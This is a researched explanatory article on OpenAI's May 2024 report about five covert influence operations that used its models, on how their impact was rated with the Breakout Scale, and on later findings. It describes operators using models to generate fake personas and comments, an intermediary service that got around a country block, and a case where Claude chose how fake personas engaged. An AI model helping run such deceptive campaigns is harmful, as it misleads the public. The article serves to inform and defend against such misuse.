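# OpenAI's May 2024 report on covert influence operations that used its models

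## What OpenAI reported in May 2024 and how it measured impact

On 30 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts used by five covert influence operations. It published a blog post, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, and a 39-page report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations*. The operations had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate, proofread and fix code. OpenAI found no sign that using its models had meaningfully increased any operation's audience. The report was the company's first of its kind, according to NPR's *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*. Its only listed author is Ben Nimmo, who has researched influence operations since 2014 and was by then principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team.

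OpenAI defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide who they are or what they want. The content need not be false, because the deception is about the source. For example, a firm that uses twenty invented Americans to argue that aid to Ukraine is a waste of money is running an influence operation, but a person who argues this under her own name is not. Nimmo made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He said that most of what these operations have posted over the years was plain opinion that broke no platform's rules, and that the problem was the fake accounts, fake websites and coordination behind it. OpenAI's usage policies similarly forbid users to attribute content to invented authors or to build automated systems that pass as real people.

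OpenAI's one notable earlier report of this kind covered hacking rather than propaganda. In February 2024, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described five hacking groups, two with ties to China and one each with ties to Iran, North Korea and Russia, whose accounts OpenAI had closed after working with Microsoft. The hackers had mostly wanted translation, research and help with code, and OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited, incremental help.

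The report covered five operations. Two were Russian: Bad Grammar, a network that OpenAI discovered and named, and Doppelganger, a campaign against Ukraine and its Western backers. Spamouflage is a Chinese network that praises China and attacks its critics. The International Union of Virtual Media is an Iranian publisher of anti-American and anti-Israeli articles. Zero Zeno is OpenAI's nickname for the work of STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm. OpenAI said it would publish such reports periodically and was still doing so in 2026, when it published a case report on a Russian campaign.

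### From an account to a rating

ChatGPT runs on hosted models, meaning models that stay on their developer's servers, so OpenAI can see what each account asked for and what the model wrote back. Its investigators could tell that the people behind Bad Grammar had asked for comments written as if by invented Americans from both political camps, and that one Spamouflage operator had also used the models to research camera lenses. The investigators used their own AI tools to analyze this material, which was in many languages, and OpenAI reported that the tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to a few minutes.

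Prompts and outputs do not show whether anyone posted the text, so the investigators searched for it on Telegram, X, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and smaller forums and websites. One matching comment might be a coincidence, but an account that repeatedly posts text matching a network's output very probably belongs to that network. Once the investigators had found such an account, they could read everything else it had posted. They found that none of the five operations relied on AI alone, because the same accounts also posted old memes and clumsy text that a person had evidently written. Earlier research helped too, since platforms, journalists and independent analysts had already described four of the five operations.

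The investigators then looked at engagement, which means likes, replies, shares and follows. Raw counts are of little use because an operation can reply to its own posts from its own accounts, as several of these did, so the investigators had to work out who had responded. Several accounts that were created on the same day and have only ever replied to one campaign's posts are unlikely to be a real audience, and a post with a thousand shares but no likes or replies was probably boosted artificially. The remaining engagement comes from the authentic audience, the real people who have no part in the operation. OpenAI rated each operation's impact on that basis.

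OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it calls threat indicators with other companies. These are traces, such as web domains, that another firm can use to recognise the same operation on its own service. OpenAI also published seven domain names so that outside researchers could investigate them.

OpenAI can therefore see how a text was written much better than where it went afterwards. In the blog post, OpenAI conceded that "we do not always know how content generated by our products is distributed". Content reaches people through accounts, websites, media contacts and followings, and much of this distribution leaves no trace that a model developer can find. If an operator rewrites a comment before posting it, or sends it to a closed group, a search for the original wording may turn up nothing. OpenAI believed that Bad Grammar had exchanged private messages with someone, apparently a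 cryptocurrency scammer, but it could only guess this from the texts that the model had produced. When platforms delete accounts, the engagement figures can disappear too. OpenAI also has no record of text that an operation produces with another company's model, or with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer seeing how it is used.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the operations' impact using the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised when he was director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. *The Breakout Scale*, published in 2020 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, sorts influence operations into six categories according to how many platforms they appear on and how many communities they reach. Nimmo set out the rules again, with examples, in an essay for Jackson, Smith and colleagues' (2022)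 guide to investigating influence operations.

An investigator has to count communities and platforms. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news or other content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or a local paper. Platforms include social networks, traditional media and the public statements of celebrities. Breakout is the spread of an operation's content beyond the accounts and community where the operators planted it. The examples in the table come from the 2022 essay.

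| Category | What puts an operation there | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet one another and that nobody else retweets |
| 2 | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
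| 3 | Several platforms, and several communities on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before mainstream media covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other high-profile person amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
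| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an Indian operation had staged |

Category 6 is worded here as it was in 2020, when a call for violence was enough to put an operation in that category, regardless of its reach. In his 2022 essay, Nimmo required a real-world effect or a credible risk of one, and excluded generic threats from people who show no sign of being able to carry them out.

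Suppose an operation invents a claim that a city's new water plant has poisoned schoolchildren, and posts it in a single Telegram channel whose readers already hate the city government. That is Category 1, even if the channel has thousands of readers. The story reaches Category 2 when the operators paste the same text onto a Facebook page and a few X accounts that only those same readers follow. It reaches Category 3 when parents' groups and anglers' clubs start sharing it on both Facebook and X, and Category 4 when a regional newspaper reports the poisoning without checking it. It reaches Category 5 when a candidate for mayor repeats the claim at a rally, and Category 6 when the city council shuts the plant.

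The scale measures how far a claim spreads, and it reflects changed opinions only indirectly, at the top rating, where somebody acts in response. In this story, the rating would still be 6 if the council had closed the plant just to end the fuss and most residents didn't believe the claim. It would have stayed at 1 if the first post had changed the vote of every reader of that Telegram channel but spread no further.

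OpenAI's May 2024 report put Bad Grammar in Category 1 and the other four operations in Category 2, the two lowest categories on the scale. An operation can move from Category 1 to Category 2 just by opening an account on a second website, even if it stays inside the community where it started and gains no new readers. Category 2 also includes operations that stay on one platform but reach several communities there. Nimmo's example is a set of Russian Instagram accounts whose memes reached Black Lives Matter supporters, gun-rights supporters and conservatives in the United States in 2019. The category number alone does not distinguish these cases, but OpenAI explained that its Category 2 rating meant activity on multiple platforms with no breakout to authentic audiences.

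A rating also applies only to a particular period. Nimmo advised treating a long campaign as a series of episodes, each with its own category. His example was Spamouflage, which spent nearly all its time in Category 2 but had a Category 5 episode in 2020, when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos about the coronavirus to 1.7 million followers. OpenAI's ratings describe what it had found by May 2024. For Doppelganger, it rated only the activity related to the use of its models, which is a small part of a campaign that had been running for years.

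### What the scale leaves out

Brookings, introducing its interview *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, counted it as a merit of the scale that analysts could use it to measure impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. Nimmo was more careful in the guide by Jackson and colleagues, where he wrote that he used the term "potential impact" deliberately, and that measuring an operation's actual effect on a society would take much larger data sets and analysis after the event. The May 2024 report uses the term more loosely, ending each case study with an "impact assessment" and omitting the word "potential".

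*Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) defines influence as the difference between what people do after exposure to an operation and what they would have done without it. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin would not accept spread as a measure of influence at all, because a person can see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, or believe it and do nothing. They cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which included 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had an average effect close to zero on people's choice of candidate. If campaigns that reach voters directly have so little effect, wide circulation cannot be good evidence of persuasion. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin also argue that an obscure story can have an effect if it reaches people who are already close to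 acting, which challenges a low rating more directly.

An operation found by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the difficulty of measuring impact. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, but the operator wanted sustained contact in support of fairly moderate political views, not virality.

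Anthropic's fuller report on the case called for new frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration", to be used alongside the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, quotes that passage and builds on it. It accepts that the scale works for operations that need virality but argues that it fails for those that never needed wide exposure. It proposes an additional framework that considers conversations between a person and an AI, how far fake personas have settled into a community, and information inside the models themselves.

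This objection is fair, because a spam network never gets contact with tens of thousands of real accounts. Yet Anthropic's case could not rise above Category 3, because it involved no newspaper, celebrity or policy response. If the contacts on each platform all fell within one community, it would be in Category 2, along with operations that nobody read. The May 2024 report contains a smaller example of the same problem. Spamouflage used a model to debug code for a website that published personal information about Chinese critics of Beijing living abroad. Such a site can frighten the people it names even if nobody else visits it.

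Nimmo's answer, in effect, is that the scale is meant for investigators who have to make decisions while an operation is still running, when their evidence is incomplete and they rarely know what the operation is trying to achieve. He therefore used only data that anyone can observe and check from the moment a post goes up, so that researchers could compare operations in real time. He suggests that it may be better to keep watching a Category 1 or 2 operation until it is clear who is behind it, and to report a Category 3 operation to the platforms first, because publicity could push it into Category 4. An operation already in Category 5 or 6 is more likely to need immediate exposure.

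Another reason to measure impact, he said in his Canadian testimony, is that operations try to look more powerful than they are. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, claimed that it had already interfered in the vote. It had actually run perhaps 100 Instagram accounts, which were already gone.

Nimmo argues that an operation fails if no audience sees its content, but he acknowledges that an audience may see it and remain unmoved. This is hard to dispute for operations that need a large audience, as most of the activity in the May 2024 report did. An operation aimed at a dozen officials also has to be seen by them, but likes and press coverage will not show whether it was.

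Other frameworks are not clearly better than the Breakout Scale. EU DisinfoLab, a European research group, compared six frameworks for assessing disinformation and found that only the Breakout Scale and its own Impact-Risk Index had clear scoring instructions. It also noted that the Breakout Scale gives more weight to reach than to harm, and that all six involve some speculation because effects are hard to tie to a particular campaign.

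Nimmo wrote both the scale and the report that applies it. The scale's rules are public, so outsiders can reapply them to any post that is still online, but only OpenAI has the prompts and outputs that connect those posts to its models.

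## The Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations

Bad Grammar was the only one of the five operations that nobody had described before May 2024, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word for it more than for the others.

### Bad Grammar

OpenAI linked the Bad Grammar network to people from Russia and named it after its faulty English. The network operated on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels where readers can comment under posts. It targeted people in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States.

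The operators first had a model debug code, apparently to automate posting on Telegram. They then asked for replies to particular Telegram posts, and at least a dozen accounts appear to have posted the results. They had the model write English comments as invented Americans from different demographic groups and both political camps, while for Russian comments they mostly gave it a theme.

The Russian-language comments accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West. The English-language comments often used the day's news, such as a story about immigration, to argue that the United States should stop supporting Ukraine. Sometimes two personas answered the same post from opposite sides. Earlier Russian operations had done this too, perhaps to attract specific audiences or to stir up division. After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March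 2024, for which the authorities detained four Tajik nationals, a new cluster of accounts began calling for unity between Tajiks and Russians.

The network's choice of channels probably limited its influence. In a sample from February, it tried to generate replies to three channels twice as often as to the next ten combined. Its most frequent target was Slavyangrad, a pro-Russian channel whose readers presumably already shared its views. The Russian operators posed as Americans in the comments of another of the three, SGTNewsNetwork. That channel was supposedly run by a conservative American veteran, but Meta had already reported that it came from Iran.

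Very few of the comments got a like or a reply. They were usually a minority of the replies under a post, so they didn't drown out other views. Some exposed the network because the operators had posted the model's refusal messages instead of the comments they wanted. OpenAI did not explain how this happened, but such mistakes are to be expected when nobody reads the text before posting it. OpenAI put the network in Category 1.

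Comment spam is much older than generative AI, and the models changed only how these operators wrote it. OpenAI published no web domains or list of accounts for Bad Grammar, so outside researchers would find it hard to tell whether the same people have come back.

### Doppelganger

Doppelganger is best known for copying the websites of real news outlets and filling the copies with anti-Ukraine articles. OpenAI banned four clusters of accounts linked to people acting on the campaign's behalf. Each cluster worked differently, which suggested that the operation had several specialised teams.

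| Cluster | Work the models did | Where the output went |
|---|---|---|
| First | Short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish | 9GAG and X |
| Second | Translation of Russian articles into English and French, and comments about the articles | Recent Reliable News, a news brand that Doppelganger had invented, and social media |
| Third | Writing and correcting articles in French | A French-language Doppelganger site |
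| Fourth | Short posts based on articles from a Doppelganger site, for readers of German | A Facebook group and page named after the site |

The clearest record of how people responded comes from the first cluster's posts on 9GAG, a site where users post memes and vote them up or down. Doppelganger's accounts there typically had celebrities or cats as profile pictures and posted in channels about pets, sports and dating. In the motor vehicles channel, one account posted a video collage of news footage from Gaza with a model-written comment about Ukraine and the US border, apparently after mixing up its videos. The post got 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes.

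That result was fairly normal. Posts on 9GAG typically received 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from accounts that also posted the campaign's content, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. Three to five accounts replied to each post with something like "lol". These accounts never engaged with anything else, and most were created on the same day. Other users often called them bots. The users who complained under the Gaza video were probably real people, since their accounts were between one and ten years old and had a wide range of other activity. In a sense, Doppelganger reached an authentic audience here, but that audience disliked its posts.

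On X, typical posts had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. Real readers rarely behave like this. Liking a post commits a person to less than sharing it, so some of the people who share a post will normally like it too. If only one in a hundred genuine sharers did so, each deciding independently, a post with 1,000 shares would have about ten likes on average, and the chance of its having none would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. Yet this was the typical pattern, which accounts set up only to share posts would easily produce. OpenAI inferred from the mismatch that the sharing was faked, but did not identify who was behind it. The one post that attracted replies had three, all of which called it a fake.

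The accounts on X usually made only one or two posts each. Their comments linked to seemingly random addresses, one of which looked like an advertisement for solar panels, and these redirected readers to Doppelganger's websites. The operators had restricted those sites so that only people in the target country could open them, but they got some of the settings wrong, so some English, German and Polish articles opened only for readers with a French internet address. One post in German called for dialogue instead of violence and linked to an article that readers in Germany could not see.

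Some operators asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia, and the models refused. OpenAI had designed DALL-E 3, its image generator at the time, to decline requests that named a public figure. OpenAI also cut off an intermediary service that the first cluster had used to reach the models. The service was linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic, and it helped people in Russia get around OpenAI's block on the country. Neither measure stopped the campaign from producing text, which was most of what the operators wanted. OpenAI rated the activity Category 2.

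Meta's investigators had by then followed the campaign for nearly two years, and their findings explain some of the clumsiness on X. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) described a "smash-and-grab" effort that kept spending heavily while losing accounts every day. At first the campaign used fairly convincing imitations of news sites' addresses. When Meta blocked these on its apps, the operators switched to redirects through unrelated addresses, which were more obviously fake. They also broke up words in their ads to get past automated filters, writing "U. kr. ai. n. e" for Ukraine, for example, which left the text barely legible. Franklin and colleagues wondered whether some of these ads served any purpose beyond showing that somebody had placed them. They argued that contractors carry on for as long as the client has a use for the campaign, and may exaggerate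 their impact to justify their budgets.

Meta also reported that Doppelganger had largely stopped linking to imitation news sites, commenting on other people's posts, running its invented news brands and using links to draw people off the apps on Facebook and Instagram, though it still used these tactics elsewhere. This seems slightly inconsistent with OpenAI's report, in which the fourth cluster wrote posts for a Facebook group and page named after a Doppelganger site. OpenAI did not date those posts, however, so they may have gone up before the tactics changed.

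A more important gap is that OpenAI counted votes, shares, likes and replies, which would not reveal a steady flow of readers to the websites themselves. Franklin and colleagues noticed that the operators were still updating the sites often, which suggested that visitors might be arriving from somewhere other than Meta's apps. However, they also quote a December 2023 analysis by the security company Recorded Future, which found negligible viewership across the network.

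The American government still treated the campaign as serious. On 4 September 2024, it announced the seizure of 32 of Doppelganger's internet domains (Pompilio, 2024, *Justice Dept. Disrupts Russian Influence Campaign, Indicts Russian Nationals*). The Justice Department alleged that three Russian organisations, Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog, had run the campaign under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. It cited internal planning documents, including one that listed Russia's preferred result in the 2024 US presidential election as a goal. The operators had paid for social media advertisements, some made with AI tools, and had used influencers to bring in readers. This is good evidence of the sponsors' aims and effort, but the announcement included no audience figures, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's low rating.

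### Spamouflage

Researchers first described Spamouflage in 2019. Meta has attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the FBI has traced some of its social media activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security. OpenAI found only a few accounts connected with it. One small cluster wrote comments in Chinese praising the Minister of Public Security's visit to Uzbekistan. This subject fits the FBI's attribution, though Spamouflage was not known to have covered it before.

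The operators used the models for office work as much as for propaganda. They asked for summaries of posts by critics of the Chinese government, sentiment analysis of large numbers of social media posts, and advice on applying for social media developer accounts. One operator had a model complete what looked like a test assignment for members of the Chinese Communist Party. In 2023, a model helped debug the visual theme of revealscum, a website that labelled critics living abroad as traitors. The models did not write the site's content.

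The network published mainly in Chinese, and less often in English, Japanese and Korean. In late 2023 it generated articles accusing Japan of polluting the Pacific with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, and investigators found them on the blogging platforms Medium, Blogspot and Ameblo. Other texts attacked the actor Richard Gere, who campaigns for Tibet, or criticised the US government and Microsoft for exposing a Chinese hacking group.

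In April 2024 the network staged a conversation on X about Cai Xia, a dissident who used to teach at the Communist Party's Central Party School. One account posted a criticism of her, and other accounts that used Spamouflage's content added ten replies. A model had written the whole exchange. The replies were probably meant to make readers think that other people cared, a tactic STOIC also used, but the exchange had no visible likes or reposts and there is little sign that anyone outside the network read it.

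None of the blogs, articles and accounts that OpenAI identified had much engagement from real people. The available figures suggested that only OpenAI's investigators had viewed some of the posts. OpenAI rated this activity Category 2.

AI-generated text was also only a minority of the network's output. Many of the accounts posted more text apparently written by people, in unidiomatic English, than AI-generated text, so the two can be roughly compared. The better English of the AI-generated text did not noticeably help, perhaps because almost nobody read either kind.

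One Spamouflage persona found a much larger audience within weeks of the report. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published in September 2024, described accounts on X and TikTok that posed as American voters ahead of the presidential election. Most got little attention, but a July TikTok video mocking President Joe Biden had 1.5 million views. It was posted by Harlan Report, a persona presented as a conservative news outlet. The persona's X account had previously posed as a military veteran in New York, then a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. The video was later taken down, according to Michigan Public (2024).

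There is little evidence that AI drove this success. Harlan Report's videos typically took footage from real American news outlets and added a short caption in capital letters. The persona had once used a profile picture that was probably AI-generated, but Graphika did not trace the video's popularity to anything a model had made. Fortune (2024) described such operations as "often a numbers game", in which more posts mean a better chance that one goes viral. AI could help by making text and images easier to produce, even if each item is no more persuasive than before. The rest of the network was still making basic mistakes. An account posing as an American journalism student with "no home in America" posted a note in Chinese about a utility bill and then deleted it.

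In February 2025, OpenAI reported on what may have been the same network. *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts that wrote more comments against Cai Xia, which was consistent with Spamouflage. The accounts also produced long Spanish articles criticising the United States, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published, in at least one case as sponsored content. OpenAI had not seen a Chinese operation do this before and did not firmly attribute the operation to Spamouflage. The comments about Cai Xia did no better than those of 2024, but OpenAI rated the operation Category 4 because the news sites were widely read.

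OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a stronger link. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement had been using it to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign governments, and the user's activity led investigators back to revealscum. From these reports and other evidence, OpenAI inferred an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which also ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. The status reports were written for superiors and may well exaggerate, but they suggest that the handful of accounts OpenAI banned in 2024 were only a small part of a large organisation, and that OpenAI could not see some of the organisation's AI use.

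### The International Union of Virtual Media

The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) was already in decline when OpenAI found it. Reuters had exposed it in 2018, social media companies had repeatedly removed its accounts, and the FBI had seized its earlier web domains in 2020. It still ran a website, and a few people associated with it were using OpenAI's models to produce material for the site.

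The operators used the models to write and proofread articles in English and French, typically the day before publication. The articles praised Iran, the Palestinians and the "Axis of Resistance", Iran's name for its alliance of armed groups and friendly governments, and attacked the United States and Israel. The models also wrote headlines and subject tags for the website. The operators generated the tags just before an article went online, probably with an automated script. On one article, the site published part of the model's reply to the request in the first two tags, along with the real tags.

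Apart from the website, OpenAI found accounts in IUVM's name on TikTok and on the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. On 23 May 2024 they had 10, 76 and 274 followers respectively, which is at most 360 people, and Russian networks are an unlikely place to find readers of English and French. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2. It published no visitor numbers for the website, where the articles appeared, so the evidence for a tiny audience comes from the follower counts and the earlier takedowns.

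OpenAI reported on IUVM again in February 2025. Its *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five banned accounts that wrote for IUVM or for STORM-2035. STORM-2035 is Microsoft's name for another Iranian operation, which runs websites in several languages. One account had written English articles for IUVM's site and French texts for a STORM-2035 site. This was new evidence that the two operations, which analysts had treated as separate, might share at least one operator.

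This operator had also become more careful, apparently rewriting the model's articles before publishing them. OpenAI used its own models to compare the meaning of the two versions and concluded that the published ones were very probably rewrites. The audience had hardly grown. An X account belonging to one of the STORM-2035 sites had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts, and OpenAI placed the activity at the low end of Category 2. Some of the banned accounts were used more for English and Spanish teaching materials than for propaganda.

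STORM-2035 returned again a few months later. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (June 2025) describes users who wrote prompts in Persian and asked for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. X accounts posing as residents of the targeted countries then posted the comments.

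## The campaign run by the Israeli company STOIC

STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran the fifth operation in OpenAI's report. OpenAI nicknamed the operation Zero Zeno. "Zeno" refers to Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, and "Zero" to how little engagement it attracted.

Little about the company is certain. *Who's behind the Israeli startup blacklisted by Meta and OpenAI?*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, identified the founder and chief executive as Ido Stossel, who had worked as a consultant on a Labor Party election campaign. STOIC's website gave 2017 as its founding date, but a source told the newspaper that the company had started only during the pandemic, and a search of the company registry found nothing. The firm advertised an AI system that would produce and automatically distribute text, images and video on topical subjects. Its media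 adviser declined to comment.

A firm like STOIC can work for anyone who pays, unlike a state's own network, such as Spamouflage, which works for one government. In CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry*, David Agranovich, a policy director at Meta, said that commercial services give more people access to sophisticated influence tools while "hiding the client who's behind them". An investigation of the fake accounts may therefore identify only the contractor. Outside companies also ran Doppelganger, but they did so for one sponsor with one set of aims. STOIC wrote about the war in Gaza, an Israeli trade union federation and an Indian election, and it seemed to be preparing a campaign in Ghana. It seems unlikely that a single client would want all of that, so STOIC probably had several or was trying to win new ones.

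The clients may misjudge what they are buying. Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies disinformation, told CyberScoop that firms can easily sell AI-driven campaigns as "some kind of miracle cure for bad publicity", although he thought the results were a little crude.

### What outside researchers had already found

Jones had reported on the network in early February 2024, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, followed within two weeks. DFRLab's *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024) described more than 130 accounts that repeated Israel's allegations against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, mostly in replies to American politicians. On 1 February, over eighty of them posted an identical claim that 10 percent of the agency's staff had links to terror groups.

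DFRLab examined 114 of the accounts and found that 111 were created on two days in September 2023, before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. STOIC may not have created them itself, since Meta later concluded that the firm had probably bought accounts from account farms, which create accounts in bulk to sell.

In March, DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) described at least 50 Facebook accounts, 18 Instagram accounts and more than 100 X accounts that promoted United Citizens for Canada, an invented non-profit. The group blamed liberal immigration policy for a supposed rise in violent Islamic movements. Some of the same accounts promoted a Facebook page called The Moral Alliance, which had one follower, but one of its posts had 448 shares. DFRLab could not tell who was behind the accounts.

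OpenAI credited this research, and its investigators found some of the company's model output on accounts that DFRLab had already identified. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), the web version of the case study, still calls the operation "previously unreported", which is misleading because only the link to STOIC and the record of how it had used the models were new.

### How STOIC used the models

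STOIC used OpenAI's models to write web articles and short comments in English and Hebrew. Operators also specified details such as age, gender and location, and the models generated fictional people with short biographies for social media profiles.

The operators could then generate both sides of a conversation. For example, one account posted a short text about the war in Gaza, and others replied with comments that the models had also generated. The accounts also replied to prominent Western figures on the left and right, usually ignoring what the person had posted. When the television host Laura Ingraham posted about Donald Trump's taste in music, one account complained in reply that Qatar was "buying up" America.

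STOIC also used the models to research people in Israel who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, the trade union federation. The models refused to supply personal information, and OpenAI did not say why STOIC wanted it. The refusal may not have hindered STOIC much, because the comments were public and a person could have looked up who wrote them by hand.

Many of the accounts had profile pictures made by a generative adversarial network, an older kind of AI in which one program makes images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. STOIC used the same face on several accounts, although anyone can easily download more such faces from the internet. Sometimes two accounts with the same face replied to the same post. DFRLab found a Facebook account called "Lia Reed" whose picture still carried the label of the website it came from, This Person Does Not Exist.

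OpenAI linked the operation to four websites that posed as activist groups: United Citizens for Canada, Non-Agenda, ufnews and the Good Samaritan, which rated American universities by how safe they supposedly were for Jewish students. The Canadian site stayed online after the platforms suspended accounts that promoted it. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that the site's text contained obvious grammatical errors and the American spelling "endeavor". A language model would probably have corrected the grammar, so a person may have written it.

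### The topics

OpenAI divided the output into campaigns by topic. The examples come from its report and from DFRLab's research.

| Topic | What the posts argued | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UNRWA | The agency employed members of Hamas | Three accounts posted the same sentence about the agency's workers more than twenty times in a day |
| Canada | "Radical Islamists" threatened the country's liberal values | A YouTube channel with one video and no views |
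| American universities | Pro-Palestinian protesters promoted antisemitism and terrorism | Comments with links to the Good Samaritan site |
| Qatar | Its investments threatened the American way of life | The reply to Ingraham's post about music |
| The Histadrut | The federation and its leaders deserved praise | Posts in Hebrew |
| India | The ruling party was bad and the opposition was good | Comments in English from May 2024 |

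STOIC moved accounts from one topic to another. Between 1 and 4 May 2024, one X account first posted something that seemed meant to establish its persona, then promoted the Canadian campaign, and then commented on India. Other accounts that had posted about Canada switched to the United States or the Histadrut. Reusing accounts presumably saved STOIC from preparing new ones, but it also helped investigators link apparently unrelated campaigns to the same operator.

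### The Indian election content

In early May 2024, STOIC began aiming English-language comments at people in India. The comments criticised the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and praised Congress, the main opposition party. India was holding a general election at the time, with voting in seven phases that ended on 1 June. OpenAI said it had disrupted some of this activity within 24 hours of its start.

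OpenAI could stop STOIC from using its models, but not from posting. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) described another network of more than fifty accounts that may have belonged to STOIC. The accounts used similar tactics and promoted STOIC's websites, but DFRLab said the link was difficult to prove. Five of the accounts had Indian names and replied to Indian politicians. On 12 May, two of these criticised the BJP in replies to one of its members of parliament, seconds apart. If these were STOIC's accounts, its Indian campaign lasted at least a week.

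Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, responded for the BJP. In a post on X, quoted in Firstpost's *'Very dangerous threat'* (2024), he called for an investigation and said it was clear that the BJP was a target of foreign interference "by and/or on behalf of some Indian political parties". OpenAI had published no evidence that the campaign was run by or for an Indian party. It had reported which party the comments praised, but neither OpenAI nor Meta identified a client for the Indian content, and a party can receive such help without asking for it or knowing about it. Neither Firstpost nor Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, included a response from Congress in its report. Calcalist wrongly reported that the content favoured the ruling party.

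Chandrasekhar also complained about the timing, saying the platforms "could have released this much earlier". OpenAI published its report two days before the last phase of voting, and four of the seven phases had taken place in May. His complaint is reasonable, because a warning about interference is most useful while people are still voting. But an earlier announcement could have brought a tiny operation far more attention than it had attracted on its own, and waiting was consistent with Nimmo's advice on operations in the lowest categories. OpenAI published no separate engagement figures for the Indian comments and reported no sign that they had affected the vote.

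### Meta's evidence

Meta published its own findings, by Franklin and colleagues, on 29 May, a day before OpenAI. Meta reported removing 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one group and 32 Instagram accounts. About 500 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, fewer than 100 had joined the group, and about 2,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The real audience was probably smaller, because STOIC appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

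OpenAI had records of its models writing the comments, whereas Meta could only judge from the text that AI had probably written some of them. But Meta could see how STOIC ran its accounts. The firm routed its connections through North American servers to hide its location. Meta's automated systems had disabled a large share of the accounts before the investigation began, and STOIC kept adding more. Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said in Calcalist's *Meta shuts down Israeli network pushing AI-generated propaganda in U.S. and Canada* that AI might let such networks produce more content faster, but that it had not really affected Meta's ability to detect them.

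Franklin and colleagues also found that real users often replied to STOIC's comments, calling them propaganda. OpenAI reported little if any engagement from outside the network, but warned that its figures might be incomplete because Meta and X had already disabled many accounts. Some real people evidently saw the comments, since STOIC had put them under posts by news organisations and politicians who already had readers. Many of the replies were hostile, as with Doppelganger on 9GAG.

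Neither OpenAI nor Meta explained in detail how it had traced the accounts to STOIC. Meta, which banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, told CyberScoop only that it had relied on technical and behavioural indicators. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, provided independent evidence of the link. According to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024), the group found that five of the campaign's websites shared an internet address. Their public source code mentioned "stoico", the name of the company's web domain, and a user whose name resembled that of a STOIC co-founder.

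### The Israeli ministry

On 5 June 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which handles relations with Jews abroad, had commissioned the campaign aimed at Americans and allocated about $2 million to it. The newspaper cited documents and four current and former ministry members. According to the article, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), the effort began in October 2023, when officials and technology companies invited Israeli start-ups to urgent meetings about becoming "digital soldiers". The ministry then hired STOIC. The fake accounts focused on more than a dozen members of Congress, many of them Black Democrats, and urged them to keep funding Israel's military.

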